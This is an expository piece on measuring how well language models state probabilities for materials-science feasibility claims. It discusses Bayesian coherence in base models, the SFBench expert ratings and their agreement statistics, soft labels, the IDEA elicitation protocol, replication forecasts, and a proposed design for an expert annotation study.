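In one example, A and B are sentences naming William Shakespeare or Jane Austen as the speaker's favourite author, and the evidence is "I prefer reading social observers." The researchers measured the probability of each author's name with and without the evidence, then the probability of the evidence after each name, using a separate run for each. GPT-4o wrote the material, which covers ten categories, each with at least five possibilities, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening conversations, for 6,460 comparisons per model.

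The models were base models from five open families, without the further training that makes an assistant. The table shows a smaller and a larger model from each family. The gradient is the size of the observed changes relative to the expected ones, and the last column gives the share of changes in the expected direction.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Gradient | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
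| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 64% → 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 | 64% → 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 70% → 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 74% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 | 74% → 76% |

Larger models were more coherent. Across all the models, the BCC had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of parameter count. It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks, but its correlations with the other two and with the amount of training were not statistically significant. Imran and colleagues contrast the result for size with earlier work that found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They suggest that the earlier, error-based measure may have penalised more confident models.

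The BCC is a correlation, so a model that made every change exactly half the right size would still have a perfect BCC of 1. The gradient measures how large the changes were relative to the expected ones. It was below 0.5 for every model, so all of them changed their odds much less than their own likelihoods implied. The researchers suspect this is related to the evidence sentences being far less probable than the short names. Noise in the expected changes would also lower the gradient.

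The finding that base models update too little is compatible with the overreaction on EDB-Bio, because the studies use different standards and different models. The BCC study, by Imran and colleagues, compares updates with the model's own likelihoods, while Igoe and colleagues compare them with experimental results. The BCC study also stops at about 15 billion parameters and excludes assistants. Sobotka and colleagues found that larger assistants' updates drifted away from Bayesian coherence over repeated rounds of a game.

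Applying the BCC to feasibility would require the probability of the outcome text if the claim is true and if it is false, which in practice means using open models. A high value would show that a model's judgements are consistent with each other but not that they are right, since a model can apply Bayes' rule perfectly to mistaken ideas about superconductors.

### Limits of the existing labels

Good calibration on Matter-of-Fact, where half the claims are feasible by design, doesn't carry over to a laboratory where one idea in ten works. If the feasible and infeasible claims in the two settings were otherwise alike, the evaluator could correct the probabilities by multiplying their odds by the laboratory's ratio of feasible to infeasible claims. A probability of 70% on the benchmark would become 21% in the laboratory. The correction is the same in every evidence condition, so it doesn't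 affect the change in log-odds between conditions.

The infeasible claims are less representative than that correction assumes, because a language model invented them. Even without obvious giveaways, a model under test might recognise subtle signs that a claim was invented, and its resolution would then partly measure its sensitivity to style. As a check, the evaluator could replace the materials and numbers in each claim with placeholders and ask for probabilities again. If the Brier score stayed well below 0.25, the wording would be revealing labels. Another check needs no labels. When the two claims in a matched pair contradict each other, their probabilities shouldn't add up to more than 1.

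Some claims have no outcome to score against, including the one-glass water claim and the expert-rated claims in SFBench. Suppose 60 of 100 experts call a claim feasible and the evaluator records the majority answer. A model that states 0.6 gets a Brier score of 0.16, and one that states 1 gets a perfect 0. The score is proper, but only for predicting the majority vote, so it favours the model that leaves out the experts' doubt. To score a probability on such a claim, the evaluator needs a reference label that preserves that doubt.

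## Collecting expert annotations of probability

A binary reference label isn't enough when a claim has no settled outcome, or when the evaluator wants to know whether the evidence justifies a model's confidence. Suppose a model gives the germanium claim a 60% chance after reading half the experiments. The claim is false, so the model's Brier score is 0.36, and an answer of 5% would have scored much better. But a list of samples and measurements without results may not justify 5%. Over hundreds of claims, a proper scoring rule gives better scores to models with the right level of confidence, but it can't show whether 60% was reasonable for this claim. To find out, the evaluator needs specialists to read the same evidence and state their own probabilities.

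### How SFBench rates claims

The closest existing dataset is SFBench, from June 2026. Costello and colleagues recruited ten specialists, with at least two in each of four fields, who wrote 197 new claims: 61 about lightweight aerospace alloys, 60 about thin-film semiconductors, 47 about lithium-ion batteries and 29 about a family of superconductors called A15. Each claim has a score on a five-level scale:

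| Score | Feasibility | Doubts |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Extremely likely | Minor or none; 95% confident that it is feasible |
| +1 | Somewhat likely | Moderate |
| 0 | Neither likely nor unlikely | No strong argument for or against |
| −1 | Somewhat unlikely | Moderate; cannot rule it out |
| −2 | Extremely unlikely | Significant; 95% confident that it is infeasible |

One claim is that certain alloys of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum become superconducting at up to 5.18 kelvin. It scores −2, because three of the five metals are magnetic and magnetism breaks up the electron pairs that conventional superconductivity depends on.

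The work had four stages:

1. In joint training sessions, the experts wrote practice claims, tried them on a language model and varied the difficulty. They were aiming for claims that models would find hard but other experts would agree on.
2. Each expert then wrote claims, scored them and explained the scores, without discussing them with the others. Where a claim mentioned a low temperature or a high pressure, the team asked for a precise value. Fewer than 10% of the claims began as a language model's draft.
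3. After the authors had checked their own claims for ambiguity, a second expert scored each one and wrote down questions and suggestions.
4. If the two scores had opposite signs, such as −1 and +2, the author revised the text and, where the feedback justified it, the score. The second expert then scored the claim again.

### Measuring agreement on a scale

Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, so +1 against +2 is as bad as −2 against +2. Costello and colleagues use quadratic weighted kappa, which squares the distance between the two scores:

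weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose two experts score ten claims and each uses every level twice. If they matched scores at random, the average squared difference would be 4. In both rows below, the experts agree exactly on six claims:

| The other four claims | Average squared difference | Plain kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
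| One level apart | 4 × 1 / 10 = 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Four levels apart | 4 × 16 / 10 = 6.4 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

In SFBench, weighted kappa rose from 0.56 before the revisions to 0.74 after them. If the experts used the levels about equally often, the root-mean-square difference between two scores fell from about 1.3 levels to about 1.0.

Some of that rise would have happened without any improvement in the claims, because the experts reconsidered only the scores that disagreed most. Suppose 20% of claims received scores with opposite signs, and the signs would still be opposite only 40% of the time if the same expert scored those claims again. Disagreement would then fall to 8% even if the wording of the claims stayed the same. To measure how much the claims improved, the team would have needed a third expert to score the final versions without seeing the earlier ones.

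### The baseline models

Costello and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5, all of which now have successors. Each model judged every claim three times, without web search. Newer models agreed more closely with the experts' scores, but all three agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other.

Random variation probably explains little of that shortfall, because the models mostly repeated their mistakes from run to run. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.91 between the runs of o1, 0.81 for o3 and 0.90 for GPT-5.

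The comparison with experts is still somewhat unfair to the models. Only the experts had a chance to resolve their worst disagreements, and they had set out to write claims that models would find difficult. The prompt also told the models to consider plausible interpretations of an unclear claim and combine them into one score, so a model's middling score may reflect a condition missing from the claim rather than doubt about the science.

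### What the five levels leave out

SFBench records far more than a binary label would, but its scores can't be used as probabilities. Only the end levels have numbers attached. If 0 means 50% and +2 means 95%, then +1 is about 73% if the levels are evenly spaced in probability and 81% if they are evenly spaced in log-odds. An expert might have meant either value or a different one. The scale also stops at 95%, so a very doubtful claim gets the same −2 as one that breaks a law of physics.

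Level 0 covers both balanced evidence and a lack of evidence. An expert who knows of two good studies with opposite results would probably choose it, and so would one who has found nothing relevant. The official wording, "no strong argument for or against", fits only the expert who has found nothing.

Revising claims until experts agree may also remove the ones that deserve a middling score. Costello and colleagues say they selected claims roughly evenly across the levels, which would put about 39 at each. But when *SMART* dropped the evenly balanced claims, it lost only 14 of the 197. The experts also found it much easier to write difficult infeasible claims than difficult feasible ones. New feasible claims tended to be either obvious or impossible to agree on without an experiment, and a test of doubt would be most useful on claims that need an experiment.

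### Votes and stated probabilities

A soft label is a reference label given as a probability or a distribution. An evaluator can make one by counting votes, so that a claim gets 0.6 if 60 of 100 experts call it feasible, or by asking each expert for a probability and averaging the answers.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, illustrate the difference with The Dress, a photograph of a dress that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold. Counting votes suggests great uncertainty about the colours, yet each viewer is quite sure of them. The same thing can happen with a scientific claim:

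| Ten experts' stated probabilities | Share voting "feasible" | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five say 5% and five say 95% | 50% | 50% |
| All say 50% and vote at random | about 50% | 50% |
| All say 60% | 100% | 60% |

The experts in the top row disagree with each other, while those in the middle row are all unsure. Neither the votes nor the average shows this difference, so the evaluator has to keep the individual answers. In the bottom row, the experts lean only slightly towards one label, but their votes make them look certain.

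Ying and colleagues recommend comparing a model's answers with the full distribution of human answers. One measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the answers in one set would have to change to match the other set. A model that outputs 50% every time is at a distance of 0 from the experts' answers in the middle row and 45 percentage points from those in the top row.

Their own data came from 117 people recruited online, who judged items from nine benchmarks on topics such as irony and moral permissibility. Each person rated each item on a slider from 0 to 100, then rated their confidence separately. Ratings clustered at both ends of the scale on some items and in the middle on others, and people were confident in both cases. For instance, they gave one remark an average of 69 for supportiveness, although the benchmark labelled it "unsupportive".

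A slider can record how much of a property something has instead of how uncertain the expert is. For example, an expert asked "How feasible is this?" might answer 60 to mean "difficult, but certainly possible". It is better to ask "What is the probability that a skilled team would obtain this result?" because this question names an event that either happens or doesn't.

Ying and colleagues also advise benchmark designers to keep items on which people disagree, unless the disagreement comes from a confusing question. This suggests changing the SFBench procedure so that authors can still rewrite unclear claims, but both scores stay in the dataset when the experts disagree about a clear one.

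### How many experts

The standard error of a vote share is:

√[p(1 − p) / n]

If half of all qualified experts would choose a given label, the share who choose it in a vote has a standard error of about 0.22 with 5 voters, 0.10 with 25 and 0.05 with 100. A three-to-two vote for a label is compatible with anywhere between about 15% and 95% of all qualified experts favoring it.

When experts broadly agree, collecting their probabilities takes fewer people than counting their votes. If their answers have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of five experts has a standard error of 0.07. If they are split between 5% and 95%, the standard error is about 0.20, hardly better than counting votes. The standard error measures how well the sample represents other experts, who could all be wrong.

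Finding 100 qualified voters for each claim is unrealistic in most of materials science. Costello and colleagues found that experts tended to write claims so close to their own speciality that a colleague in the same field might not be able to judge them confidently. Asking a few specialists for probabilities is more practical, but with fewer answers, the quality of each one matters more.

### The IDEA protocol

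Researchers have developed several structured methods for collecting such answers. One is the IDEA protocol, named after its four steps:

1. Investigate. Each expert studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest, a highest and a best estimate, with reasons.
2. Discuss. The group sees everyone's estimates without names, and a facilitator asks why they differ.
3. Estimate. Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates. Nobody has to agree with the group.
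4. Aggregate. An analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, for example by averaging them.

*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) tested the protocol on 25 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Other teams had already tried to replicate these claims by repeating the studies with new data. Five groups of five people, mostly graduate students and early-career psychologists, estimated the chance that each replication had succeeded. Facilitators asked anyone who was confident they knew the result to stay out of the discussion. Each claim took about half an hour, split equally between private work and discussion.

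The average estimate was on the correct side of 50% for 21 of the 25 claims (84%). With so few claims, the true rate could be between about 64% and 95%. Discussion lowered the average Brier score by 0.03. Of the 625 individual estimates, 254 improved, 121 got worse and 250 didn't change.

*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed advice for clinical trials, much of which would suit feasibility claims. It recommends 10 to 20 experts, a file of relevant evidence sent out in advance, a practice question, and two independent specialists to check the wording. Each expert is also asked how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between their lowest and highest estimates.

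The lowest and highest estimates can separate the two meanings of SFBench's level 0. An expert with a lot of balanced evidence might say 50% with a range of 40% to 60%, while one with no evidence might give the same estimate with a range of 10% to 90%. The evaluator needs to tell experts what the range means, because a single claim turns out true or false, and neither outcome shows what its "true" probability was. The range could be defined as how far the expert's estimate might move after another day of reading.

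Both rounds of estimates belong in the dataset. After experts discuss a question, their estimates are no longer independent, so the first round is the better guide to how much they differ. The second round is probably the better basis for an average. Keeping individual estimates also lets other researchers combine them differently. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* presents a range of methods for doing so.

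### Forecasts of 3,000 papers

The largest test of such forecasts comes from SCORE, a DARPA programme on the credibility of social and behavioural research. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers by two teams. The repliCATS team used structured groups like those in the study by Wintle and colleagues. Replication Markets used surveys and a market in which people traded assets linked to replication results, with the price serving as a probability.

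Independent researchers tested 37 of the papers. Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76. Median accuracy was 73% for the markets (range 68% to 76%) and 68% for the structured groups (range 59% to 78%), a difference of about two papers. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives accuracies of 76% and 78%, which come from the best-performing measure and make the forecasts look better than the medians do. It also reports that none of the programme's three automated methods was consistently effective.

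These results show that informed people can produce useful probabilities, but evaluators should check whether experts do better than a simple rule. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, a market's starting prices, based only on the original studies' p-values, were 76% accurate, and accuracy fell to 69% after people had traded. Experts can also be badly wrong as a group. Wintle and colleagues describe a study of preclinical cancer research in which 73% of expert forecasts predicted that a replication would succeed, but none of the five replications did on the criterion used.

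Replication rates also depend heavily on how "success" is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports rates from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions. An expert who gave every paper a 50% chance would be too optimistic under one definition and too pessimistic under another.

### What to record

For each claim, the richer annotations that Mohammadi and colleagues found missing from their datasets should include:

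- the event that the probability refers to, including the smallest effect that counts
- the date of the judgement and the latest date of any literature the expert could consult
- the conditions under which the claim should hold, such as dose, temperature or composition
- the exact evidence that the expert read
- each expert's lowest, highest and best estimates, before and after any discussion
- the expert's reasons, and whether any doubt comes from missing evidence, conflicting evidence or an unstated condition
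- the expert's speciality, and whether they recognised the result

The record should contain a separate probability for each evidence condition, because a single expert score per claim can't show how much the evidence should have changed a model's answer. Here is an invented example for the germanium claim:

| Evidence shown | Experts' average | Model | Model's Brier score | Squared gap from experts |
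|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Half the experiments | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| All outcomes | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Measured against the binary label, the model improves steadily as it gets more evidence, but its probabilities differ from the experts'. The experiments included no results, so they didn't change the experts' average probability, but they moved the model's by 35 points. The outcomes made the experts nearly certain, while the model remained much too unsure.

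If the experts' average is the right probability, the squared difference between it and the model's probability is the part of the model's expected Brier score that a better answer would have removed. Unlike a score against the majority vote, this measure favours a model whose answers are as uncertain as the experts'.

### The cost of annotating every condition

Mohammadi and colleagues used 19 sets of evidence for each claim: the claim alone, the three full sets, and five random samples for each of the three half-evidence conditions. With 615 claims, that makes 11,685 judgements for each expert.

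One expert would need 584 hours at three minutes per judgement. At the half hour that Wintle and colleagues allowed, one expert would need about 5,840 hours, or around three years of full-time work, and a group of five would need five times that. Removing duplicates would reduce the work slightly, because a claim with only two outcomes has only two possible halves, so some of its five samples must be identical.

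Even with unlimited money, one expert couldn't make all these judgements independently. A model starts each run with no memory of the previous one, but an expert who has read that germanium didn't raise the transition temperature can't go back to judging the claim alone. Showing the expert the least evidence first solves only part of the problem, because two random halves of a list together cover about three quarters of it, so an expert judging the second half would have seen more than half the list. Jiang and colleagues also warn that when experts estimate two related quantities, they are likely to anchor one estimate on the other. An expert might therefore adjust too little for new evidence, which would lead the evaluator to underestimate how much that evidence should matter.

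Outcomes shown for one claim may also reveal the answers to other claims from the same paper. The papers are public, so a specialist may have already read them.

### A smaller design

A more realistic plan is to annotate a subsample and divide the experts between conditions. The evaluator could choose 60 claims, each from a different paper, and recruit 20 experts in four groups of five. Each expert judges every claim once, under one condition only:

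| Group | Claims 1–15 | Claims 16–30 | Claims 31–45 | Claims 46–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim alone | Half the experiments | Half the outcomes | All of both |
| B | Half the experiments | Half the outcomes | All of both | Claim alone |
| C | Half the outcomes | All of both | Claim alone | Half the experiments |
| D | All of both | Claim alone | Half the experiments | Half the outcomes |

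Every claim gets five probabilities under each condition. Because each group works under all four conditions, an unusually optimistic group won't make one condition look better than the others. The members of a group always see the same evidence, so they can discuss a claim without revealing evidence that another member hasn't seen. For the two half-evidence conditions, the evaluator should draw one random half of the evidence for each claim and give the same text to the experts and the models.

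This plan requires 1,200 judgements. With the full IDEA procedure, each expert would spend 30 hours and the whole panel 600 hours, about a tenth of the time a single expert would need for the original design. Without the discussion, the panel would spend 300 hours.

The results would be precise on average but not for individual claims. If first-round estimates for the same claim and condition have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 0.13 for one claim. Averaged over 60 claims, the error due to differences between experts falls to about 0.016. The design can therefore show whether seeing only half the experiments should generally make a reader less certain, which the claim about overcommitment depends on. It can't determine the right probability for an individual claim such as the germanium one.

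Finding the experts would be the hardest part. SFBench had ten experts for four fields, and this plan needs 20 who can all judge the same claims, so the evaluator should probably keep to one field, such as batteries. Matter-of-Fact has just enough material for one field. Its 4,400 test claims come from roughly 260 papers, or about 65 papers per field if the test set is evenly divided.

Every claim in Matter-of-Fact already has a binary label, so the experts' probabilities can also be scored. If the probabilities they give when shown only the claims score no better than a constant 50%, a model that disagrees with those probabilities hasn't necessarily made a mistake.
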